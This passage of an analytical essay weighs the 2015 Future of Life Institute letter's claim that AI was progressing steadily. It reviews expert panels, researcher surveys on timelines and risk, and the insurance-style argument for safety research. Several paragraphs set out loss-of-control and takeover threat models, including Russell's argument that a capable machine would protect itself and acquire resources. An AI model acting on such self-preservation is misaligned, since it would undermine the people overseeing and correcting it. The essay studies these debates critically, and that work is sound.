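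That is a reasonable ground for doubting a runaway process, but it doesn't show that improvement would stop near the human level. The two men admitted that nobody had studied the question formally and that self-design might still bring "significant jumps" in ability. Dietterich had given GiveWell a more practical reason for doubt in 2014. A learning assistant he had worked on could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. But disk space is unlikely to be a permanent obstacle, and Dietterich did not rule out a chain reaction.

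Despite their doubts, Dietterich and Horvitz urged computer scientists to investigate loss of control "via any pathway", even if the risk was very small and far off. One pathway they had in mind was an autonomous system with access to weapons, financial markets or equipment for making biologically active molecules. Without careful human oversight, such a system could do great harm, and it "would not need to be particularly intelligent" to do it. This is a stronger case for research than the AAAI panel had made, because it holds even if the sceptics are right about general intelligence. Dietterich and Horvitz still considered the nearer-term risks more important.

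### The Stanford study's first report

The committee in charge of AI100 had expected to spend several years organising its first report. Grosz and Stone (2018) recall in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that within a few months, AI was entering daily life and attracting public attention so quickly that the committee shortened the schedule. Barbara Grosz of Harvard chaired the committee, and Peter Stone of the University of Texas chaired the panel of 17 that wrote the report. The panel drafted sections in one day at the AAAI conference in February 2016.

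AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) covers eight areas of life in a typical North American city. In the summary, the panel called the field's progress over sixty years "patchy and unpredictable". Elsewhere, it wrote that the field was advancing at "an ever-accelerating pace" and that AI technologies improve in "a continual, incremental way". The first and last descriptions are compatible, since the first refers to the whole history of research and the last to the technology people use, but few readers would sum up all three as steady progress. The panel found no general-purpose AI, and each application had needed years of specialised work.

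The panel was much more confident about impact. Its main example was transport, where it predicted that self-driving vehicles would soon be commonplace, people would own fewer cars and live further from work, and traffic jams would become obsolete. It also expected AI to replace tasks more often than whole jobs in the near term. Five years later, AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) acknowledged that the rapid progress predicted for fully autonomous driving had "failed to materialize".

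The 2016 panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own, and the panel thought nobody was likely to in the near future. It worried more that fear of AI might slow the technology or drive it underground, which would hold up work on safety. It recommended more expertise in government and more money for research on fairness, security, privacy and effects on society. Loss of control, which Horvitz had put on the study's original list, is not among these priorities.

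In the report's most disputed sentence, the panel wrote that the "race of superhuman robots" seen in science-fiction films was not in prospect, "or probably even possible". Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, objected that the panel gave no argument or evidence for this. To his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly claimed that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared the panel to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

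Russell read a lot into a remark about film robots that included the word "probably". But he was right that the panel offered no argument for it. If the panel did mean superhuman AI in general, it disagreed with much of the profession, since Dietterich had told GiveWell that most AI researchers thought human-like general intelligence was possible. Grosz and Stone later wrote more cautiously that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction", which is a claim about the present. They also explained that the panel had deliberately given little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, so the report's moderate tone was partly an editorial choice.

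### Five statements from one circle

The opinions in these texts hardly changed from 2009 to 2016: AI was improving at separate tasks and would affect society more and more, general intelligence was probably not near, and the risks should be researched anyway. The letter contains the same opinions except the one about general intelligence, which would have put off signatories like Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk.

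Such stability over seven years would be impressive if five separate groups had reached the same view. But Horvitz had a hand in all five texts, as chair, author or member of the Stanford committee. He and Dietterich were also the third and second names on the letter, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thanked both for comments on the priorities paper. The texts lean on one another too. The Future of Life Institute's letter cites the AAAI panel as a precedent, Horvitz modelled AI100 on that panel, and the October 2015 article recommends both as examples to follow. A comparison of the membership lists with the 112 earliest signatories shows how far the groups overlapped:

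| Group | Members | Had served on the AAAI panel | Among the letter's earliest signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2008–09 | 25 | all | 8 |
| AI100 standing committee, 2016 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| AI100 study panel, 2016 | 17 | 5 | 5 |

Most members of each group are not on the early list of signatories, though some may have signed later, so these bodies were not made up only of the letter's supporters. But their members came from a small circle of senior researchers, most of them in North America. Grosz and Stone conceded that haste had left their panel less varied in geography and discipline than it should have been.

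The AAAI panel is the most useful of the five as a check on the letter because its members can't have been repeating the letter's claims. It reported more than five years earlier, before the Future of Life Institute existed and before most of the field had accepted deep learning. The support for safety research also carries some weight because it came from people who thought the worst outcomes unlikely and disliked the alarm about them, although researchers who ask for more research funding have an interest in getting it.

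The five texts share the signatures' weakness as evidence of a "broad consensus". Horvitz, Dietterich and the panels drew on long experience with their colleagues, but they did not poll AAAI's members or any other large group of AI researchers.

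## What did surveys of AI researchers find?

Before January 2015, no one had formally surveyed AI researchers on whether their field was progressing steadily. Pollsters usually asked when machines would match people, a question the letter left open. The first large survey with a direct question about the pace of progress ran in May and June 2016, and any earlier evidence is indirect or informal.

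### Polls before 2012

The earliest poll dates from 1972, shortly before Lighthill's damaging report on AI. Donald Michie, a machine intelligence researcher at Edinburgh, published the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field, but only as a graph (*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, 1973). Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give the numbers behind the graph as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably counts of people. If so, one person thought a computer with adult human intelligence was 10 years away, 17 said 20 years, 19 said 50 years and 25 said more than 50.

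Some of the 67 also answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial. Michie described the field's first 25 years as "fitful growth" and saw no objective basis for predicting how fast it would develop.

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the meeting there that had launched AI as a field. The organisers asked participants, many of them prominent researchers, for the earliest date at which machines could "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 who voted, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". The wording probably explains some of this pessimism, because only 14% chose "never" when the organisers asked how soon people would understand the brain's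 architecture well enough to simulate human thought by machine.

Two small polls followed at conferences for people with a special interest in human-level AI. In 2009, 21 participants gave a machine a 50% chance of passing the Turing test, in which it has to pass for a person in conversation, by 2040. In 2011, 35 participants at another conference gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2050. The polls asked different people, so the shift from "never" to "within forty years" in five years is unlikely to reflect a change of view across the field.

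### Hanson's question about pace

The economist Robin Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, came closest to asking about the letter's claim. In *AI Progress Estimate*, written after a 2012 conference on probabilistic methods in AI, he used the words "steady progress" and guessed that over twenty years such methods had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues with twenty years in the field roughly agreed with his estimate. Over the next five years he put the same question to other researchers he met, about 15 people in all. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of human-level AI, tabulated their answers.

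AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) shows little acceleration before the letter. Melanie Mitchell estimated that analogical reasoning had come 5% of the way and Murray Shanahan estimated 10% for knowledge representation, both at an even pace. Aaron Dollar thought robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way but was speeding up. On 4 January 2015 Hanson added two answers from "a closed meeting", presumably the one in San Juan, which he attended. One was from Francesca Rossi, who estimated 10% for constraint reasoning, the search for solutions that satisfy many conditions at once, and thought progress had slowed. She also signed the letter, which is consistent with her answer because one subfield can slow while the field as a whole advances.

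The answers changed after the letter. David Kelley saw acceleration in data analysis (July 2015), Henry Kautz in language (April 2016) and Jeff Legault in robotics (July 2016). All three thought it had begun within the previous two to five years. If they were right, "steadily" described the two decades before about 2011 quite well but was already going out of date when the signatories used it.

Hanson's polling is weak evidence because he asked so few people and they had no agreed way to measure how far AI was from human ability. Boi Faltings told him that programs for constraint satisfaction, which is essentially Rossi's field, had passed human level twenty years earlier.

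Four days after the letter appeared, Katja Grace, who worked at AI Impacts, pointed out in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015) that estimates like these conflict with the dates researchers gave in other polls. A subfield that covers 10% of the distance in twenty years needs another 180 years at the same speed, and one that covers 5% needs another 380. Yet polls put human-level AI only thirty or forty years away. Grace suggested that Hanson might have happened upon slow subfields or researchers who were hard to impress. It's also possible that people who gave early dates expected AI to speed up a great deal, in which case they did not believe that a steady pace would continue.

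### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the survey that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they sent a short online questionnaire to four groups. Two groups had attended conferences, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and the other on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build general rather than specialised intelligence. The other two were the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

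The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

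| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 2050 | 19% |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 31% |

The overall figures depend heavily on who replied. People from the conferences made up 36% of those invited but 68% of those who replied (115 of 170). Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the AGI meetings, so these people knew who was running the survey. On average, the conference group put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about 36%, while the other 55 respondents put it at about 20%. Combining all the replies gives 31%. Weighting each group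 by the number of people invited gives about 25%.

The median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also depends on who replied. Three groups gave a median of 2048 or 2050, but the AGI group sent the most replies and brought the overall median forward to 2040. The AGI group's median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI was 90%, compared with 50% among the most cited authors.

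The most cited authors' answers were still not reassuring, since their 21% included an 8% chance of existential catastrophe. But these averages come from 29 people, so a few very worried respondents could have raised them considerably.

Respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year, and 4% did so for the 50% chance and 16.5% for the 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their calculations, which also made the dates earlier. The median year for a 90% chance, 2075, is therefore the median among people who thought HLMI would become that likely at some point.

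Other sceptics did not answer the questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades and had given a keynote talk at Müller's conference, called it biased and "a waste of time". He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom had tried to avoid loaded terms such as "singularity", but their invitation to the most cited authors mentioned that the answers would appear in a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so anyone who thought the subject silly could tell what the survey was about.

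To learn what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than that group's median, so Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected it later, though they acknowledged that the sample was very small. Answers from three people who agreed after a personal request are weak evidence of what the other 25, or Dreyfus, thought.

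Müller and Bostrom didn't ask about the pace of progress, but some respondents mentioned it in the comments box. *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, on the website of Müller's PT-AI conference, includes remarks from several people who later signed the letter. Bart Selman thought that large data sets, more computing power and AI techniques together seemed to be speeding the field up. Stuart Russell wrote that "current progress is rapid" and thought it was time for the field "to grow up". Benjamin Kuipers was more cautious, because he thought progress that looks unstoppable can meet an unexpected barrier. He compared AI to the mathematician David Hilbert's plan to mechanise mathematics, which looked far more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Kurt Gödel had proved a theorem that nobody had expected.

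Russell and Selman were already describing faster than steady progress two years before they signed. But comments were optional, and people with strong views are more likely to leave them. Mark Bishop used his to complain about the sample, which he suspected would be too optimistic unless Müller and Bostrom drew it from a broad range of engineers working in AI.

Support for safety research did not necessarily depend on expecting HLMI soon. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), published a month before the letter, two supporters wrote that they expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to start soon because they thought it would take several decades. Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to gauge opinion rather than make well-founded predictions.

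### The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a much better survey, run in 2016. It was sent to 1,634 researchers who had published papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the most important in machine learning, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation offered payment and did not mention the subject, so a researcher who disliked talk of superintelligence had less reason to ignore it than Dreyfus had to ignore the earlier survey. The Future of Life Institute was among the funders, but the questions are public, so anyone can check them for bias.

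According to the paper, 67% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and only 10% thought it had been faster in the first half. An appendix gives slightly different figures, 65% and 11%, with 24% who saw no difference. Acceleration is compatible with the letter if "steadily" means without stalling, but if it means at a constant speed, only about a quarter of these researchers agreed with the letter.

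The paper reports this as a finding about machine learning as a whole, but the question was about each respondent's own area. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which reproduces the wording, shows that respondents named the research area in which they had worked longest, divided their time there into two halves, and compared the rate of progress "in your area" between the halves. Some named all of machine learning, and others named a speciality such as speech recognition. Each respondent received only a random selection of the survey's questions, so about 111 people answered this one, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*.

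The median respondent had been in the field for six years, and so compared roughly 2010–13 with 2013–16. Deep learning won the ImageNet contest near the end of the first period and spread through the field during the second, so most respondents were likely to notice a difference. The survey is good evidence that machine learning sped up in those years but very weak evidence about the decades before. It also missed people who had left a stagnant area, and those who had never published at a machine learning conference because they worked on something else.

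Researchers with more experience were less impressed. Respondents also estimated what fraction of the way to human-level performance their area had come since they joined it. From these answers AI Impacts calculated how long the rest would take at the same average speed, counting from 2020:

| Time in the research area | Responses | Median years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
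| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years (included in the row above) | 8 | 142 |

Differences in experience explain part of the gap between the survey and Hanson's polling, which gives a median of 372 years by the same method. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Someone who joined in 2012 has seen mostly years of fast progress, while someone who joined in 1990 averages those years with many slow ones. Both groups may be right about what they saw. However, the calculation assumes that progress continues at a constant speed, and most of the respondents had just reported that it was accelerating.

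### How the wording changed the answers

Grace and colleagues defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had. Machines had to accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", without human help. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by about 2061. When Grace and colleagues asked the question in the same way as Müller and Bostrom, the median was 2057. Both the definition and the people surveyed had changed, so the later dates may not mean that researchers had become more cautious since 2013 in spite of deep learning.

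The survey directly tested how much wording mattered. A random half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 50% chance of existing, and their median answer was 40 years. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 40 years. If the two halves held similar views, the second half's median should have been close to 50%, but it was 30%. Grace and colleagues knew of no good reason to prefer either version, so they averaged the two.

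A second test had a larger effect. Some respondents first estimated when machines could do particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then when machines could do every occupation. Their median estimate for a 50% chance of this full automation of labour was 90 years, compared with 40 for HLMI. These estimates are inconsistent because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, and HLMI cannot come first. The discrepancy was even greater among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates. Their median probability within twenty years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

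Thinking about specific jobs, such as surgeon or salesperson, probably reminds people how much each one involves, while "every task" stays abstract. Whatever the reason, most respondents can't have had a settled date in mind before they were asked. About a third said they had thought little or very little about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive.

Grace and colleagues asked about past progress in only one way, so nobody knows how much the wording affected the answers. Those answers are probably more reliable than the forecasts, since respondents were describing progress they had experienced.

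### Who did not reply in 2016

Four-fifths of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted did not answer. To check for non-response bias, the team used websites and public profiles to compare respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents. They called the differences small and ruled out a large bias from the characteristics they measured.

The differences between respondents and non-respondents were somewhat larger than "small" suggests. Non-respondents had an average of 4,528 citations against 2,741 for respondents, and 11.1 years in the field against 8.6. Women were 10% of the non-respondents and about 5% of the respondents. This may not matter for forecasts of HLMI, because neither seniority nor citations predicted the dates people gave. It could matter more for the question about pace, because experienced researchers reported slower average progress and were under-represented.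 Even if the true share who saw acceleration was somewhat below 67%, it was very likely well above the 10% who saw the opposite. The comparison can't show whether respondents and non-respondents with the same experience and citations held different opinions.

Machine learning researchers may also differ from the rest of the field, though their predicted dates don't seem to have differed much. Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which Toby Walsh asked almost the same question and got medians of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists. The differences within Grace and colleagues' own survey were much larger. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia predicted a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America.

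### What researchers thought of the case for safety research

The 2015 letter called for more research on making AI safe, and Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers whether society should give such research more priority. Of those who answered, 48% wanted more, 12% wanted less, and the rest were content with the current level.

The definition of AI safety research was broad and included ways to make algorithms easier to interpret, mathematical verification of software, policy research and studies of existential risk. A respondent who wanted reliable medical software could therefore answer "more" without worrying about superintelligence.

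The researchers were more divided about the danger that worried Russell. The questionnaire quoted his summary of it from a discussion on the Edge website. Russell thinks the danger comes from a machine's ability to make good decisions, whether or not it is conscious. The goal people give it may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. Like Bostrom, he expects a sufficiently capable machine to protect itself and acquire resources. He adds that a system that controls many variables, but whose goal depends on only some of them, will often push the others to extreme values, and one of these may be something people care about. Dietterich and Horvitz's car that speeds to the airport is a simple example, if its goal includes the arrival time but not the pedestrians.

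Respondents gave their opinions on three questions about this argument:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does it point at an important problem? | Not a real problem 11%; not important 19%; moderately important 31%; important 34%; among the most important in the field 5% |
| How valuable is work on it now, compared with other AI problems? | Much less 22%; less 41%; as valuable 28%; more 7%; much more 1.4% |
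| How hard is it, compared with other AI problems? | Much easier 7%; easier 19%; as hard 42%; harder 23%; much harder 10% |

Of the researchers surveyed, 70% thought the problem raised by arguments for AI safety was at least moderately important, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. AI Impacts saw "broad support" for both the premises and the conclusions of these arguments. That is right about the premises, but the 63% figure is a poor result for anyone who wanted to persuade researchers to switch to safety work. Many respondents may have thought the problem was real but that it was too early to make progress on it.

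Respondents read an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. Only 29% thought the argument was probably right, while half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median respondent also gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI.

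Respondents gave a median probability of 20% that HLMI's long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely good" and 5% that it would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Müller and Bostrom's figure for existential catastrophe was higher, at 18%, but it is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise much more than a median. The difference is therefore not evidence that researchers became less worried between 2013 and 2016.

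### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, who had signed the letter but thought the alarm about superintelligence was mistaken, ran a rival poll in March 2016. The AAAI sent his single question to 193 of its Fellows. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10–25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% "never".

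Etzioni published these figures in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline denying that experts thought superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so 92.5% of the Fellows appeared to agree with him. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes comments from some of the Fellows. One expected superintelligence to take centuries, "But not never." Another called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and compared him to Donald Trump.

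In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist who was also working on Grace's survey, objected that Etzioni had asked for a date, not about a threat, and had inferred that people who gave a distant date were not worried. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". He and Dafoe wrote that even if most experts place a catastrophe more than 25 years away, that is no reason to ignore it, just as it would be no reason to ignore climate change. They also pointed out that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was close and thought the dates in his own survey were too early.

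They were right about the main point, since asking researchers only when they expect something doesn't show whether they fear it. But their own use of the numbers had flaws. They wrote that more than half of the most cited authors who replied to Bostrom saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, but did not mention that only 29 had replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. They also suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI "inevitable". Those respondents had only picked a period in which they expected it, which is a weaker claim.

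Dafoe and Russell called the two surveys "entirely consistent", which is roughly true of the dates. The median answers of the most cited authors were a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 and a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that. Anyone with those views would have had to choose "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. The "never" answers are less consistent. In Etzioni's poll, 25% of respondents said superintelligence would never arrive, while only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said there would never be an even chance of HLMI. The difference may be because superintelligence is harder to achieve than HLMI. But Etzioni's poll was quick and came from the Fellows' own society, so it may also have reached sceptics who, like Dreyfus, had refused to answer Bostrom.

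In November Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump. He and his critics agreed that scientists should judge claims about AI's risks by data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about urgency. According to *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016), Etzioni considered malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" over the next 50 to 100 years, but not urgent.

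### Which parts of the letter's claim the surveys support

The surveys support the claim that AI was progressing, at least in machine learning, where "steadily" was if anything too weak a word. For the rest of AI the evidence is thin. Hanson's small group of experienced researchers mostly described slow, even progress before 2015. Their answers fit "steadily" better than the 2016 survey does, but they give little support to the idea that human-level AI was on its way.

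The surveys offer little direct evidence about impact. Müller and Bostrom, and later Grace and colleagues, asked about AI's effect on humanity only on the assumption that high-level machine intelligence already existed. The closest evidence about ordinary AI is that the 2016 respondents expected 20 of 32 specific abilities to become feasible within ten years. They presumably also expected AI to affect society more, but the survey had no question about this.

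The 2016 survey also gives a reason to be careful about the 2015 letter's claim of a "broad consensus". Respondents' forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist varied enormously, yet more than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the timing. Researchers could evidently overestimate how much their colleagues agreed with them, and the letter's signatories may have done the same.

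## How does the argument get from steady progress to safety research?

Most of the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 thought progress in their area had sped up, but most also thought work on the danger Russell described was less valuable than other work in AI. So people can agree that AI is advancing without agreeing that safety research deserves more money. The 2015 letter moves from the first claim to the second in four paragraphs and leaves out several steps of the argument.

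### The steps of the argument

The Future of Life Institute's letter contains five premises. Its conclusion needs three more, which the signatories left out.

1. AI research is progressing steadily (stated).
2. AI's impact on society is likely to increase (stated).
3. The potential benefits are huge, but there are also potential pitfalls (stated).
4. Until now the field has worked mostly on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose", and not on making AI benefit society (stated).
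5. There are concrete lines of research that people can pursue today (stated).
6. The research can succeed (left out).
7. It would not happen anyway (left out).
8. Work now is worth more than the same work later (left out).

Conclusion: research on making AI robust and beneficial is "important and timely", and there should be more of it.

Researchers may be able to start on a problem without being able to solve it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote at the end of the priorities paper that AI researchers have a duty to ensure that AI's impact is beneficial. They added that they "believe that this is possible", but gave no argument for it.

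The remark about neutral techniques shows that the field had neglected this research, but not that the neglect would continue. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who both signed the letter, had written in 1994 that society would "reject autonomous agents" unless someone found a credible way of making them safe. Russell and his co-authors quoted this to support more research. But if Weld and Etzioni were right, companies would have to pay for the research anyway in order to sell their products. That is plausible for self-driving cars, whose makers can be sued, but much less so for studies of how automation affects wages or how to control a machine that nobody has built, because no customer is asking for either.

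The signatories wrote that progress in AI "makes it timely" to study its benefits to society. Progress may well make the subject more interesting, but that doesn't mean a dollar spent on it in 2015 would do more good than a dollar spent in 2025, when researchers would know more about the systems they were trying to make safe.

### Growing impact and a small chance

The priorities paper contains two separate arguments, and neither depends much on progress being steady. The short-term argument rests on AI's growing impact, because faults in AI systems can do more harm as people rely on them more. This would have held even if AI research had stopped in January 2015, since companies would still have spent years putting existing methods into hospitals, banks and vehicles.

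The long-term argument concerns systems that could learn from experience as broadly as people do and surpass them at most cognitive tasks. Russell and his co-authors argued that if there is a "non-negligible" probability of such systems in the foreseeable future, extra research is justified to keep them robust and beneficial. They thought few researchers would say with great confidence that the probability was negligible. Someone who thinks progress is slow or uneven can accept this argument, but it is harder to accept for someone who shares Etzioni's view that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon.

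To show that a small probability is enough, the three compared the research to home insurance. People insure their homes although a fire is unlikely, because the premium is modest and the loss would be severe. The reasoning fits a simple formula. Fund the research if

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance of the bad event, r is the share of the loss that the research would avert, L is the size of the loss, and c is the cost.

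The figures in the following examples are invented, except for one borrowed cost. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, and the insurer would pay for all of it, so r is 1. Then p × r × L is $300, and a policy that costs $250 is worth buying. Real policies usually cost more than the average payout because insurers have expenses. People buy them anyway, since losing a home is much worse than losing the same sum a little at a time. L should therefore measure how bad the loss would be for the owner, which may be more than the price of the house.

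For AI, p is really two chances multiplied together. Russell and his co-authors argued only that human-level AI might arrive, but its arrival is not itself a fire, and it has to go badly as well. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it arrives and a 10% chance that it then causes a catastrophe. That makes p 1%. Let L be $100 trillion and c $10 million, the sum that Musk promised for research in January 2015. The result then depends entirely on r:

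| Share of the loss averted (r) | Expected benefit (p × r × L) | Compared with a cost of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 100 times the cost |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | equal to the cost |
| 1 in 10 million | $100,000 | a hundredth of the cost |

The insurance comparison doesn't help us choose between these rows. A homeowner knows r because the insurer has signed a contract to pay, but no one has guaranteed that AI safety research will work, and no one outside humanity could compensate it for a catastrophe. The research has to make the catastrophe less likely or less severe, so it is more like an untested smoke alarm than an insurance policy. The values of p differ too, because the homeowner's comes from long records of house fires, while p for AI is a guess.

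All three missing premises are about r, and no increase in p or L can make up for an r of zero. If the research fails, r is zero. It is also zero if companies would have done the same research without extra funding, because the funding then averts nothing. If people could do the work equally well in twenty years and still be in time, funding it now gains nothing either.

A supporter can reply that r doesn't have to be large. In the example, the research pays for itself if it averts one part in 100,000 of the loss, which seems a low bar for competent people working on a neglected subject. Hardly anyone was working full-time on aligning advanced AI, and the first few researchers in a field usually find the easiest results. But if L is big enough, the same reasoning justifies almost any project with some tiny chance of preventing disaster, including projects that work against each other, such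 as slowing AI down and speeding it up. Russell and his co-authors avoided the worst of this problem by asking only for a "modest investment".

### Rutherford's moonshine

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argues that the probability of human-level AI is not negligible by citing two eminent scientists who dismissed a technology too soon. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, arguably the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1956 Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge".

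The two stories show that an expert's confident "never" can be wrong, but not how often, because both are about dismissals that failed. Physicists have also correctly dismissed perpetual-motion machines, but people rarely tell stories about correct dismissals.

Predictions about AI have often erred in the other direction. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, described this record in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), published two months before the letter. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive, and concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". Experts' predictions in the study looked no different from other people's, and predictions tended strongly to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were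 made. Müller and Bostrom warned of the same pattern in their survey paper.

If nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, however, nobody knows that it is far off. In the same article, Brooks called the time scale "a completely open question" but also wrote that dangerous AI would most likely take centuries. The first statement is enough for the long-term argument, and it undermines the second.

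Part of the Rutherford story weakens the case of the letter's supporters. A physicist in 1932 who took nuclear energy seriously and wanted to make reactors safe could have done hardly anything useful. Nobody had thought of the chain reaction, and nobody would discover uranium fission until 1938, so the physicist could not have known what a reactor would contain or how it might fail. But Szilard demonstrated the crucial uranium reaction in March 1939, and the first nuclear weapons followed six years later, so anyone who had waited for the demonstration would have had very little time. The case for starting safety research in 2015 therefore depends heavily on whether AI research was then more like nuclear physics in 1932 or in 1939, and Rutherford's mistake is not evidence either way.

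Müller and Bostrom gave an argument without any dates. They knew of "no compelling reason" to think that progress in AI would stop, though it might need deep new insights, and no compelling reason to think that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity. They concluded that people should investigate superintelligence and its risks. This is the only version of the argument that depends much on progress itself, and it requires only that AI keep advancing, even if slowly or unevenly.

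The argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who is unconcerned. Müller and Bostrom asked only for an investigation. Not knowing whether superintelligence is dangerous is a good reason to investigate it, as long as that takes few resources, even though a sceptic could object that there was no compelling reason to think it would be bad for humanity either. Bart Selman held a similar view, though he was much less worried. He told Popular Science that the work resembled that of theoretical physicists who calculate the effects of some cosmic cataclysm. On this view, there is nothing to guard against until someone shows that runaway AI is feasible in principle.

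### What the research would consist of

About half of the priorities paper is about AI that people were already using or expected soon, and that half begins with economics. It proposes research on which jobs machines would take over, in what order, and how that would affect the wages of less skilled workers. It also proposes studying whether the resulting inequality would follow lines of race, class and gender, and which policies could help, such as apprenticeships, changes to the minimum wage or a basic income. Since unemployment tends to make people unhappy, it suggests looking at groups who have lived well without needing to work, such as aristocrats in antiquity and many citizens of present-day Qatar.

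The questions in law and ethics are just as practical, and none of them depends on human-level AI. How should a self-driving car weigh a small chance of injuring someone against the near certainty of expensive damage? Could a ban on autonomous weapons define autonomy precisely enough to be enforceable? If armies are allowed to use such weapons, who is responsible for what the weapons do? How should the right to privacy limit AI systems that interpret surveillance footage, phone calls and emails?

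The technical research falls into four parts: verification, validity, security and control.

Verification means proving that a system has certain properties, which the paper sums up as "Did I build the system right?" Outside AI, researchers had already checked the whole of seL4, the core of an operating system, against a mathematical specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes. AI is harder to verify because a robot's designer only partly understands the world it acts in, and a learning system changes as it learns. The long-term example is a program that rewrites itself. Ideally it would accept a new version only after proving that version safe. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot prove its own consistency, and for related reasons a program cannot in any straightforward way prove that it can trust the reasoning of a successor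 as powerful as itself. Russell and his co-authors wrote that it was "not yet clear" whether anyone could overcome this problem.

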